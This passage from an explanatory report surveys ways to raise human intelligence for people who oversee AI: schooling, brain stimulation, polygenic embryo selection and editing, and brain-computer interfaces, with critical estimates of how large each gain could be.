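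In one partial exception, *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*, older adults who practised several mental control skills became better at remembering to do things at the right time. The gain is useful, but it is weak evidence of a general improvement because this kind of remembering depends directly on some of the skills they had practised.

### Schooling

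Schooling has a much better record. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) analysed 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. It described education as the most consistent, robust and durable method yet found for raising intelligence.

More intelligent people tend to stay in education longer, so comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate its effect. The studies dealt with this in different ways, and Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, list the average gain for each:

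- 5.23 points a year in studies of children born just before or just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling.
- 2.06 points a year in studies of reforms that raised the school-leaving age.
- 1.20 points a year in studies of higher education, which adjusted for people's earlier test scores.

The largest gain comes from children tested at about the age of ten, so it is weak evidence about adults. The figure for higher education is more relevant but less reliable. A childhood test is an imperfect measure of a person's ability when they start university, so adjusting for it removes only some of the original difference between people, and the analysis wrongly counts the rest as an effect of education. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this in one large British dataset, the gain fell to 0.4 points a year. At that rate, a 30-point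 gain would take 75 years of university, if the gains simply add up. The corrected figure is uncertain too, because the dataset used an adult numeracy test as a substitute for an IQ test.

It is also unclear whether schooling changes the brain or just makes people better at taking tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob left that question open, according to Medical Xpress (2018). Some evidence points to a broad effect. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved their working memory and reasoning as well as their knowledge.

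School may improve thinking where a few hours of one brain-training exercise do not, because school is so varied. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that it gives people knowledge and better mental strategies, and makes heavy demands on memory and reasoning for years.

A small experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which advanced programmers got better results, suggests that knowledge may matter more for overseers than a higher IQ. Teaching overseers the subject they have to check is more worthwhile than giving them a stimulant or a brain-training program, even if it does not raise their IQ.

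### Brain stimulation

Stimulation is supposed to speed up learning by putting the brain in a more receptive state while a person practises. The main methods do this in different ways:

- Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current through electrodes on the head to make the brain cells underneath more excitable.
- Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses a coil held against the head. Its changing magnetic field creates a current in the brain that is strong enough to make cells fire, and repeated pulses can alter their excitability for some time afterwards.
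- Vagus-nerve stimulation sends electrical pulses to a nerve that runs from the brainstem through the neck. The signals prompt the brain to release chemicals involved in alertness and learning, so the pulses have to coincide with the practice.

These mechanisms make faster learning plausible, but improving one skill may impair another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh, who used tDCS while people learned a numerical task. Stimulating one brain area helped people learn the material but made their use of it less automatic. Stimulating a different area had the opposite effect. Studies of other stimulation methods have found similar trade-offs in mental calculation and visual attention.

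A researcher who measured only learning speed in that experiment would have reported a success. Trials of stimulation therefore need to test skills that might get worse as well as those that should improve. They also need a convincing sham treatment, because people who believe a device is helping them may try harder. An overseer needs many abilities at once, so a trade-off that suits someone practising a single skill could do an overseer more harm than good.

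### Algernon's law

Some writers on enhancement would expect these small gains and trade-offs because of "Algernon's law". The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation temporarily makes a mouse and then a man more intelligent. As Tsvi Benson-Tilsen states the law in an overview of methods for strong enhancement, if evolution could have made a change to the human brain but did not, the change probably either does nothing for people's reproductive success or harms it. So if intelligence helps people to survive and have children, any change that raises it must either have a drawback or be one that evolution could not make.

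Evolution could easily have raised the level of a brain chemical, so if more dopamine made everyone think better without drawbacks, humans would probably have more of it already. The stimulant results fit this argument, since people on the drugs were more persistent but less systematic.

The law leaves several ways to improve the brain:

- The cost may no longer matter. A brain that used more energy could have been fatal during a famine, but would be affordable for someone with plenty of food.
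- People may want something other than reproductive success, and be willing to pay for better thinking in ways evolution would not favour.
- Evolution works through small inherited changes, so it could not have produced an implanted memory device, and it may never have brought together the combinations of genetic variants that adult gene editing might one day make possible.
- The brain may be in poor condition. Treating an iodine deficiency or getting enough sleep restores abilities that evolution did provide.

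A reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview objected that the law assumes evolution has finished optimizing human intelligence. Evolution is slow, and humans may still have been competing with one another in ways that favored greater intelligence. If so, some improvements with few drawbacks may remain. The law is best used as a reason to look for hidden drawbacks, but it cannot show that a particular drug or device will fail.

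### Is weak enhancement worth pursuing first?

In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's overview, one reader proposed starting with the easiest improvements and using the extra intelligence to develop stronger ones. Researchers could use a drug or a stimulation device themselves as soon as it worked, whereas children born with genetic enhancements would need decades to grow up.

Small gains could also matter if enough people had them. If everyone gained 3 IQ points, the number of people above 160 would slightly more than double. But the method would have to work for people who are already exceptional, and stimulants seem to help weaker performers more.

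A reply to the reader argued for working directly on the science needed for strong enhancement rather than starting small. Working on a method that adds a point or two takes time away from one that might add 30. Small effects are also hard to measure, so weak methods aren't easy to develop. A researcher testing a slightly better stimulant would need hundreds of volunteers to tell whether it worked.

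Increasing the dose of weak methods or combining them may not produce a strong effect either. Doubling the dose of a stimulant does not double the benefit, and Roberts and colleagues note that too much dopamine may impair thinking, as too little does. Taking two similar drugs could run into the same limit. The benefits of methods that work in different ways might add up, but researchers would first have to develop and test each method.

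Weak enhancement is a poor first step towards strong enhancement unless the research also shows how to produce larger gains. A precise brain stimulation experiment that identified what limits learning could be valuable even if its participants improved very little. Researchers would probably learn much less from another trial of an existing stimulant, though the results might still help an employer decide what to offer night-shift overseers.

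## How far could genetic methods raise intelligence?

Most plans for strong enhancement, a gain of about 30 IQ points or more, rely on genetics. Fertility clinics can already choose among embryos, which would probably add a few points on average. The methods that might add 30 or more depend on laboratory steps that researchers have not yet worked out in humans. Except for gene editing in the adult brain, these methods would apply to future children, who would have to grow up before they could oversee AI.

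### How researchers build a polygenic score

Thousands of genetic variants (places where people's DNA differs) each shift intelligence by a tiny amount. To find them, researchers collect DNA and intelligence test scores from hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much the average score changes with each copy of a variant a person carries.

A polygenic score adds up these estimates. Suppose each copy of one variant is associated with an extra 0.1 IQ points and each copy of another with a loss of 0.05. For someone with two copies of the first and one of the second, the two variants add 0.15 points to the score. A full score includes thousands of variants or more.

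The variants in a polygenic score do not necessarily affect intelligence. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant with no effect can act as a marker for a causal one nearby. Markers are good enough for prediction, but editing a marker that has no effect would not change intelligence.

Researchers judge a polygenic score by its R², the share of the variance in people's test results that the score explains. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a score with an R² of 4.3%. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities* cites a later figure of up to 11% for cognitive abilities. Even that is far below the 60–80% that Karavani and colleagues assumed genes explain in total.

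According to *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores*, a polygenic score for education predicts intelligence better than a polygenic score for intelligence does, because the education sample is more than ten times larger. Researchers can collect more data on education because asking people how many years they spent in education is much easier than testing their intelligence.

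### Siblings and ancestry

A genetic score that predicts well among unrelated people can be less useful for choosing between siblings. Suppose parents who carry certain variants also tend to live near good schools. Researchers would then attribute part of the schools' effect to the variants. Differences in ancestry can cause the same error. Embryos from one couple have the same ancestry and would grow up in the same home, so this part of the prediction does not distinguish between them, as Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains.

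Researchers can check for this by testing whether the sibling with the higher score also has the higher ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out that this check matters most for embryo-screening companies, because their product only compares embryos from the same family.

The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical review, reports that in a large British dataset, the variants' direct effects on a person's cognitive ability had a correlation of −0.59 with their apparent effects through the family. Variants that seemed to help a child directly therefore often seemed to do harm when the parents carried them. Bias in how volunteers joined the study may explain part of this, but a simulation of strong bias did not reproduce all of it.

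Scores also work less well in people whose ancestry differs from that of the original sample, which is usually European. A marker that is inherited with a causal variant in one population may not be in another, and variants differ in frequency between populations. In *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), researchers from the embryo-screening company Herasight compared groups of American children. The effect of their score was 66% as large in African Americans as in European Americans, and 59% as large in East Asian Americans, though there were only 136 children in the East Asian group. The gain from choosing an embryo by its score would shrink in the same proportion.

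### The gain from choosing an embryo

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs and can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo. Parents could then choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence. The expected gain, compared with picking one at random, follows in three steps. Take 10 embryos and an R² of 0.12:

1. Among unrelated people, the score's predictions have an SD of 15 × √0.12, or 5.2 IQ points.
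2. Embryos from one couple vary less. Their scores scatter around the average of the two parents' scores, as *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping* found in IVF families, and in theory they have half the variance of the general population. Their SD is therefore 15 × √(0.12 ÷ 2), or 3.7 points.
3. The highest of 10 random draws from a normal curve is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean, and 1.54 × 3.7 is about 5.7 points.

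If i(n) is the expected top value among n draws, in SDs, the general formula is:

expected gain = 15 × i(n) × √(R²/2)

| Number of embryos | i(n) | Gain at R² = 0.05 | Gain at R² = 0.12 | Gain at R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 | 11.9 | 24.3 |

The formula accounts for the smaller variation in scores among siblings, but not for the misleading family effects described above. If a difference in score has only 80% as much effect between siblings as between strangers, the gain is 80% of what the formula predicts.

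Karavani and colleagues tested a similar formula by simulating embryos from the DNA of real people. With their score, choosing the best of 10 embryos gained about 3 IQ points, and choosing the best of 5, a typical number for one IVF cycle, gained about 2.5. The formula above gives 3.4 and 2.6 points.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated a much larger gain of 11.5 points from selecting the best of 10 embryos. They used the same statistics but assumed that the predictable differences between embryos had an SD of 7.5 points, which corresponds to an R² of 0.50. No published score comes close to that R², so their estimate applies to a far better score than the one available in 2019, which Karavani and colleagues used.

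Improving the score helps more than adding embryos. Quadrupling the score's R² doubles the gain, but getting the same increase by adding embryos would mean going from 10 to nearly 600. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which draws on evidence from 2016 and 2017, estimated that common variants could support an R² of at least 0.33. That would put the limit for the best of 10 embryos at about 9 points.

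Losses during IVF also remove much of the benefit. The best embryo may not survive freezing, may fail to implant, or may be lost to miscarriage, and the parents have to use the next best. When Branwen included these losses for two real groups of patients, the expected gain from the 2016 score fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points. Better scores would raise those numbers, and younger women usually produce more eggs, but the 5.7 points in the table are for 10 embryos that would all lead to a healthy birth.

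The gain for any one family is also uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents who choose from 10 embryos using a genetic score with an R² of 0.15. Their child's expected IQ would be about 106, but 95% of outcomes would fall between 88 and 125, and the child would have about a one in four chance of being below average. The researchers also studied large families with grown children and found that the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them.

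### What companies claim

Live Science (2026) names four companies that sell polygenic embryo selection: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Not all of them offer predictions of intelligence, but Herasight does, and its paper contains enough detail to estimate the gain in intelligence.

Herasight's researchers report that their genetic score has an R² of 16.4% on a short reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They tested the score on 4,642 sibling pairs whose data they had not used to build it. Its effect was 88% as strong between siblings as in the population. Using the sibling result in the formula gives a gain of about 5.8 points for the best of 10 embryos.

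The researchers argue that the true effect is larger. The UK Biobank test has only 13 questions, and people's scores change a good deal when they retake it. This random error hides part of the link between genes and ability, and correcting for it raises the gain to about 7.4 points. The correction is standard, but it assumes the test is a noisy measure of general intelligence. If the test partly measures a narrower skill with words and numbers, 7.4 is too high. A smaller American sample, in which children took ten different tests, gives about 6.7 points after the same correction.

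Outsiders cannot fully check these results. Herasight withheld the details of its algorithm for commercial reasons, and the journal's editor acknowledged that nobody could independently verify the score's R² without them. One of the three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper unless the company supplied the details. Herasight's researchers repeated their analysis with a score built from public data, which supports their general conclusions about siblings but does not confirm how well the company's own product works.

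Before Herasight published its paper, The Infinitesimal estimated that choosing the best of 10 would gain about 3.5 points with the score then available and 6 points with the best possible score of this type. The company's uncorrected result is just below that maximum, so the two sides disagree less about the size of the gain than about whether it is worth having. The Infinitesimal notes that a person's IQ result changes by 8 points on average when they retake a test a month later. Those changes are random and cancel out over many people, so a lasting 6-point gain would still raise the group's average.

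Customers should also check which embryos a company is comparing. The gap between the highest and lowest of 10 embryos is twice the gap between the highest and the average, so the same score can appear to offer 11 points instead of 5.7. The average is the better baseline, because parents without a score would pick more or less at random and would rarely pick the lowest.

All of these gains are predictions. According to Branwen, the first baby chosen with a polygenic score was born in mid-2020, so no selected child is old enough for an adult IQ test. A randomised trial would need about 140 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain.

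Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* claims that polygenic embryo screening is ready for use against disease. Professional societies have warned that it is not ready for clinical care, according to the review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, also advises against routinely choosing embryos by these scores alone, partly because nobody has established the long-term effects on children's health.

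### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

A woman can safely provide only a limited number of eggs. If researchers could turn skin cells into stem cells, and those into eggs, a couple could have hundreds of embryos to choose from. Branwen expected this to add one or two standard deviations (15 to 30 IQ points) in practice. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Herasight considers the technique a priority, because the small number of embryos limits what its tests can achieve.

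Branwen's upper figure seems too optimistic under the formula. With 500 embryos and an R² of 0.12, the gain is about 11 IQ points, and even a million embryos would give only 18. To gain 30 points from 500 embryos, parents would need a score with an R² of about 0.87, which is more of the variance than genes are likely to explain. Having more embryos to choose from helps, but it does not produce strong enhancement.

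Iterated embryo selection would use the same technology to repeat the process. Researchers would:

1. create embryos from several couples and read their DNA;
2. take stem cells from the embryos with the highest scores;
3. turn those cells into eggs and sperm;
4. combine them to make new embryos, and start again.

Each round reshuffles the remaining DNA, creating new differences to select from. If selecting the best of 10 added 5.7 points in every round, six rounds would add 34. Later rounds would probably add less, because selection uses up the variation and reshuffling separates markers from the causal variants they stand for.

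Shulman and Bostrom thought that selection among ordinary embryos would have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, they concluded that making eggs and sperm from stem cells could allow very large changes if the technique worked in humans. Developing that technique is also the main technical obstacle to repeated rounds of selection, according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. Branwen thought a dozen rounds might be necessary, at a cost of $1 million to $100 million. The final embryos would have DNA from many people, so parents who wanted a child closely related to them would have to give up much of the gain.

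### Selecting chromosomes

People have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and pass on a mixture of the two. An ordinary embryo gets some high-scoring chromosomes and some low-scoring ones, whose effects largely cancel out. Chromosome selection would avoid this by taking the higher-scoring copy of each chromosome.

A simple estimate of the gain leaves out the sex chromosomes and treats the other 22 pairs as equal in size. Choosing one of each parent's two copies for every pair makes 44 choices. The better of two random draws averages 0.56 SDs above the mean, so all 44 choices together raise the score by 0.56 × √44, or about 3.7 SDs, compared with 1.1 SDs for the best of 10 embryos. At an R² of 0.12, that is about 19 IQ points in a single generation.

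This would be hard to carry out because reading the DNA of a sperm or egg normally destroys the cell, and Branwen knew of no way to choose the chromosomes that go into an embryo.

Iterated meiotic selection is a related idea. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, shuffles a cell's two sets of chromosomes and leaves one set in each new cell. Researchers would trigger meiosis in the laboratory, select the best of the new cells, fuse them in pairs and repeat, without making an embryo each time. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could raise a score by more than 10 SDs in a few months for very roughly $100,000. Researchers would first have to learn how to trigger meiosis so that the resulting cells keep growing.

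### Editing many variants at once

Gene editing changes DNA directly, usually with CRISPR, which guides an enzyme to a chosen place in the genome. Editing can add variants that neither parent has. To change intelligence much, researchers would need to make many edits in the same cell, which is called multiplex editing.

Suppose, as a simplification, that 10,000 variants with equal effects, each present in half of all chromosomes, together explain 35% of the variance in IQ. Changing one copy of one variant would then add about 0.13 points, so a 30-point gain would take about 240 edits. Real variants differ in the size of their effects, so starting with those that have the largest effects would reduce the number of edits.

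Each edit would also have to change a causal variant, because changing only a nearby marker would have no effect. Selection can rely on markers because an embryo inherits a marker together with the DNA around it. For editing, researchers would therefore need to know much more about each variant than they need for a polygenic score. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight told SynBioBeta that multiplex editing "may be quite a few years away".

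### Can the gains reach 50 points?

Benson-Tilsen estimates that germline methods, which change the DNA a child is born with, could add about 50 IQ points. He starts with an existing genetic score that explains about 12% of the variance in IQ. This means the score has a correlation of 0.35 with IQ, which he rounds down to a third. If researchers raised a genome's score by 10 standard deviations, IQ should rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, since one standard deviation is 15 IQ points.

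Human DNA varies enough to make a gain of ten standard deviations (SDs) possible in theory. If a genetic score consisted of 1,000 equally important variants, each present in half of all chromosomes, a genome with the better version of every one would score about 45 SDs above average. A ten-SD gain would require less than a quarter of that increase.

The estimate's weaker assumption is that IQ keeps rising linearly with polygenic score. In a study of 500,000 people, the highest score would be about 4.7 SDs above average, where the formula predicts a gain of about 24 IQ points. No one could have checked the formula beyond that level, which is where most of Benson-Tilsen's 50-point gain lies.

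The best argument that intelligence would keep rising in proportion to the number of helpful genetic variants is that it seems to depend on very many small effects that add up. The Infinitesimal observes that complicated machine-learning models have not predicted other traits better than simple additive ones. But that evidence comes from ordinary genomes, which mix helpful and unhelpful variants, and nobody has observed a person with thousands more helpful variants than usual. If many of these variants work in the same way, for example by making the same brain cells more active, their combined benefit could level off or turn into harm.

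The calculation also uses the score's effect among unrelated people. If changing the DNA has 88% of that effect, as Herasight's sibling results suggest, the gain falls from 52 points to 46. If it has half that effect, the gain is 26 points and no longer counts as strong enhancement.

Even the full gain of 50 points (3.3 SDs) would fall short of Benson-Tilsen's goal, which is to create many people who are 7 SDs above average. He wants this because he thinks that safely developing very advanced AI requires solving philosophical problems that are too hard for people alive today. A 50-point gain would bring children to 7 SDs only if they would otherwise have been at least 3.7 SDs above average, an IQ of about 155.

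### The epigenetic step

A cell with the right DNA may still be unable to grow into a healthy baby. The cell's epigenetic state, which consists of chemical marks on the DNA and the way the cell packages it, helps determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm have special epigenetic states that prepare them for development. For some genes, only the mother's copy or only the father's should be active, and mistakes in this pattern can cause serious disorders.

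A stem cell grown for months in a laboratory dish is not in the same state as an egg or a sperm. Researchers would have to know which state leads to healthy development and then put the cell into it. Benson-Tilsen considers both problems unsolved and calls the second the main bottleneck. Most of the stronger methods depend on solving it, because they involve changing cells in the laboratory and then producing a child from them.

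A polygenic score depends only on the DNA sequence, so an embryo could have an excellent score and still have the wrong genes switched on. Animal experiments could expose many such errors, but subtle effects on a human brain might not appear until a child was several years old.

Benson-Tilsen suggests avoiding part of the problem by taking chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised eggs, where they are already in the correct state. Researchers would then have to move the chromosomes without damaging them, and would have fewer opportunities to change the DNA.

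### Linked traits and other biological risks

Many variants affect more than one trait, so selecting for intelligence can change others. The Infinitesimal lists genetic correlations between IQ and several traits, including 0.21 with autism, −0.25 with conscientiousness and −0.10 with agreeableness. Conscientiousness and agreeableness matter for oversight because an organisation would want the people who check an AI system to be careful and cooperative.

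These links hardly matter for small gains in IQ but could matter a great deal for large ones. If genes affect both traits equally strongly, a 5.7-point gain would lower conscientiousness by about 0.1 SDs, too little to notice in one person, while a 50-point gain would lower it by about 0.8 SDs. Similarly, if a condition affected 1% of people and had the same genetic correlation with intelligence as autism, its rate would rise to about 1.2% with the small gain and 5% with the large one. These figures are linear extrapolations beyond the evidence, as is the 50-point estimate.

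Herasight's evidence is more reassuring. Its researchers compared their score with 20 psychological traits in American children and found that higher scores mostly went with better outcomes, such as fewer symptoms of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. They found no increase in autistic traits. But the children were unrelated, so family background may explain some of the results. Comparisons between siblings for 19 diseases were also mostly favourable, though many estimates were imprecise.

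The risks of embryo selection also depend on which score is used. The Infinitesimal calculates that choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score for education out of 10 could raise the risk of bipolar disorder by about 40%. Intelligence scores that borrow data from studies of education may carry a similar risk. Herasight says its score does not use such data.

Parents could use several scores at once and reject embryos with a high risk of illness. Carmi Lab notes that selecting on several scores substantially reduces the gain in each trait, because the embryo with the best score for one trait is rarely the best for another. Stronger methods would make such compromises easier, and Benson-Tilsen argues that they could also make children exceptionally healthy. But these methods could protect only the traits that researchers had thought to measure.

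Embryo selection leaves the DNA unaltered, but editing can cause off-target changes, at places that resemble the intended one. Even a cut at the right place can delete a stretch of DNA or rearrange a chromosome. Newer editors that avoid cutting both strands reduce this danger but can still make mistakes.

Small error rates add up over hundreds of edits. If each edit had a 0.1% chance of causing serious damage, about 21% of cells would be seriously damaged after 240 edits. In germline work, researchers could edit stem cells, read the DNA of the survivors and discard the damaged ones. Editing an embryo directly is riskier, because its cells may end up with different edits and a test of a few cells could miss the damage.

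### Editing the adult brain

Editing genes in adults' brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and adults could consent to it. In a 2023 analysis on the reading list of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Denecke and Korpan argue that such editing might significantly raise an adult's intelligence. Benson-Tilsen's "optimistic ceiling" for the gain is two or three SDs, or 30 to 45 IQ points. He bases this estimate on reasoning about the obstacles, and no experiment supports it.

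The first of those obstacles is getting the editor into brain cells. The brain has tens of billions of nerve cells, and the blood-brain barrier keeps out most large molecules. Harmless viruses can carry an editor into cells, but they have little room for instructions, and the immune system may attack a second dose. Hundreds of edits would probably not fit into one treatment. Many cells would receive only some of the edits, and others would receive none.

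DNA damage is harder to manage in a living brain than in germline work, because researchers cannot read the DNA of every treated cell and remove the faulty ones. Most nerve cells also last for life, so the damage would stay. A researcher could discard the faulty cells if they made up 21% of a laboratory dish, but the same proportion in a living brain could be catastrophic.

The edits would also do less in an adult. Some variants affect intelligence by changing how the brain grows and connects before birth and in childhood. Editing them later would not rebuild those connections, and some of the genes involved are no longer active. Other variants affect how brain cells work throughout life, and editing those could still help. Nobody knows how much of the total effect comes from each kind.

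The same genetic edits could raise intelligence much less in an adult than in an embryo. As a rough example, suppose a set of edits would add 50 IQ points in an embryo, but half of the effect depends on early development and only half of the adult's brain cells receive the edits. If the benefit is proportional to the number of edited cells, the adult would gain 12.5 points. That would be more than any drug has achieved in healthy people, but well short of strong enhancement.

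Doctors would almost certainly try brain editing first on patients with a severe disease caused by one faulty gene, for whom the possible benefit justifies the danger. Success would show that an editor can reach enough cells safely, but it would reveal little about the effects of changing hundreds of variants in a healthy brain.

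## What can brain-computer interfaces add to human thought?

Surgeons could implant a brain-computer interface (BCI) in an adult who already oversees AI, without waiting for a genetically enhanced child to grow up. About a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted BCI in clinical trials, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). The implants help people with paralysis use computers and let some people who have lost their speech talk through a synthetic voice. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent.

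### From neuron to action

Nerve cells communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. When someone tries to move a hand, cells in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, change how often they fire. They usually still do this after a spinal injury, because the damage only stops the signals from reaching the muscles. A BCI intercepts the signals earlier:

1. Electrodes in or near the brain detect the electrical activity.
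2. A chip filters out noise and counts the spikes in each fraction of a second.
3. A decoder, which is a program trained on recordings of the person attempting known movements, estimates what they are trying to do.
4. A computer acts on the estimate, for example by moving a cursor. The person sees the result and adjusts.

Speech decoders work in a similar way. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes a trial by Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company. The implant records from brain areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords. Software turns the signals into speech sounds and then words, and a computer speaks them in a copy of the patient's voice. One participant, Kenneth Shock, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually causes paralysis. He trained the decoder by speaking aloud, then by mouthing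 words silently, and finally by imagining speech without moving.

Writing signals into the brain is much harder than reading them. A decoder only needs a statistical link between brain activity and known words or movements, and the user can see its mistakes. To write a thought, engineers would have to know which cells represent it and make those cells fire in the right pattern. But a pulse from an electrode sets off many neighbouring cells at once.

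The right pattern would also differ from person to person. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of copying a skilled pianist's brain activity into someone else, where the copy would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscle control, hearing and past experience. Jiang accepts that stimulation may speed up learning but doubts that it could replace practice.

### Where to put the sensors

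Sensors closer to the nerve cells pick up more detail, but putting them there is more dangerous.

| Device | Position | What it detects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrating electrodes | Inside the outer layer of the brain | Spikes from individual cells or small groups | They damage tissue, and the signal can fade |
| Surface array | On the brain, under the skull | Combined activity of many cells | Surgeons still have to open the skull |
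| Blood-vessel device | In a vein beside the motor cortex | Weaker combined activity, through the vessel wall | It has few electrodes and may cause a clot |
| Ultrasound | Outside the skull, beneath it or over a gap in the bone | Changes in blood flow | Blood flow lags behind nerve activity |

Penetrating electrodes have produced most of the highest speeds and accuracies. Surface arrays have come close for speech, while blood-vessel devices have mostly let people make simple selections on a screen. The American company Synchron inserts its device through a vein in the neck, so surgeons do not have to open the skull.

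### Speech and typing

Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS at 62 words a minute. The decoder got about 9% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and about 24% with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) improved the accuracy in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*. Their participant, a man with ALS, had 256 electrodes. With the 125,000-word vocabulary, the decoder got 97.5% of his words right over more than eight months, and he held conversations at about 32 words a minute. This is accurate enough for daily life, but only a fifth as fast as a clear spoken presentation.

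Surface arrays can be fast too. *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2023) reports decoding speech at 78 words a minute in a woman paralysed by a stroke, with about 25% of words wrong and a vocabulary of roughly 1,000. Members of the same group later removed most of the delay. *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication* (Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produced sound in steps of 80 milliseconds, so the voice started before the user had finished the sentence.

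People can also type by trying to move their fingers. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that a participant with a spinal injury typed 22 words a minute on an imagined keyboard and got 1.6% of words wrong.

Neuralink claims 75 words a minute for its speech implant, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). The article warns that the prototype has no scientific or regulatory certification, while other research groups publish their results in peer-reviewed journals. A speed also means little without an error rate. In October 2026 Musk predicted that within a few years the output of Neuralink's implants would far exceed the fastest human speech or typing, a rate that none of these results comes close to.

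### Neuralink's cursor record

Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. In November 2026, Neuralink said it had implanted devices in more than 30 people and had permission from the US Food and Drug Administration for a pivotal trial, the kind of study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental.

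Researchers often test cursor control by asking people to select highlighted targets on a grid. A common formula for the score is:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

N is the number of possible targets, so each correct selection on a grid of 1,000 squares counts as about 10 bits. At that grid size, Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second would mean slightly more than one correct selection a second.

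The record comes from a single participant. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) cautions that laboratories use different tasks and formulas, and that this result comes from Neuralink's own technical report. The company's previous record was 10.39 bits per second. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* cites a 2017 Stanford study in which three people scored between 1.4 and 3.7.

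Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports Neuralink's claim that the average able-bodied person scores 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. So the company's best participant now slightly outperforms an average mouse user. That is remarkable for someone who cannot move their hands, but a healthy person would gain very little over a mouse. The test also shows people which target to choose, so it measures how fast they can follow instructions, not how fast they can come up with ideas.

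### Surgical risks and signal loss

Surgery to place electrodes in or on the brain can cause bleeding, infection or seizures. Someone who cannot speak may reasonably accept those risks, but a healthy reviewer who can use a keyboard has much less reason to. Will Biederman, who designed a chip that Neuralink licensed for its early implants, told Infobae that nobody really wants a hole in their head. He now runs a company that is trying to avoid the need for surgery.

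Neuralink reported that its device had caused no serious harm in its first 21 participants, but that is too few people to rule out an uncommon complication. If 21 people have no serious events, the true rate could be as high as 13% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

Implants can also lose their signal. In Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, some threads pulled out of the brain and only 10–15% of the electrodes kept working, according to Popular Science. In the second patient, 39% worked. Neuralink says its later changes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants.

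Even when the electrodes work, the recorded signals drift from day to day, which makes the decoder less accurate. Neuralink's participants spent an average of 55 minutes a week recalibrating it. The company used more than 50,000 hours of recordings to train software that is less affected by drift. This reduced calibration for some users from 10 minutes a day to 10 minutes a week. In one experiment, a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration.

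### Merge Labs and ultrasound

Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, wants to avoid placing electrodes in brain tissue. When it launched in January 2026, it said it would connect with nerve cells through molecules and send information by methods such as ultrasound. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says the approach combines "biology, devices, and AI" and is intended to provide much higher bandwidth than existing BCIs. The announcement contains no experimental results, and OpenAI is an investor. According to Infobae, Merge raised $252 million but has not explained what products it plans to sell.

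Researchers at Forest Neurotech, a non-profit where two of Merge's founders worked, used ultrasound to detect brain signals linked to hearing in people with head injuries. Detecting a response to sound is still far from decoding a thought.

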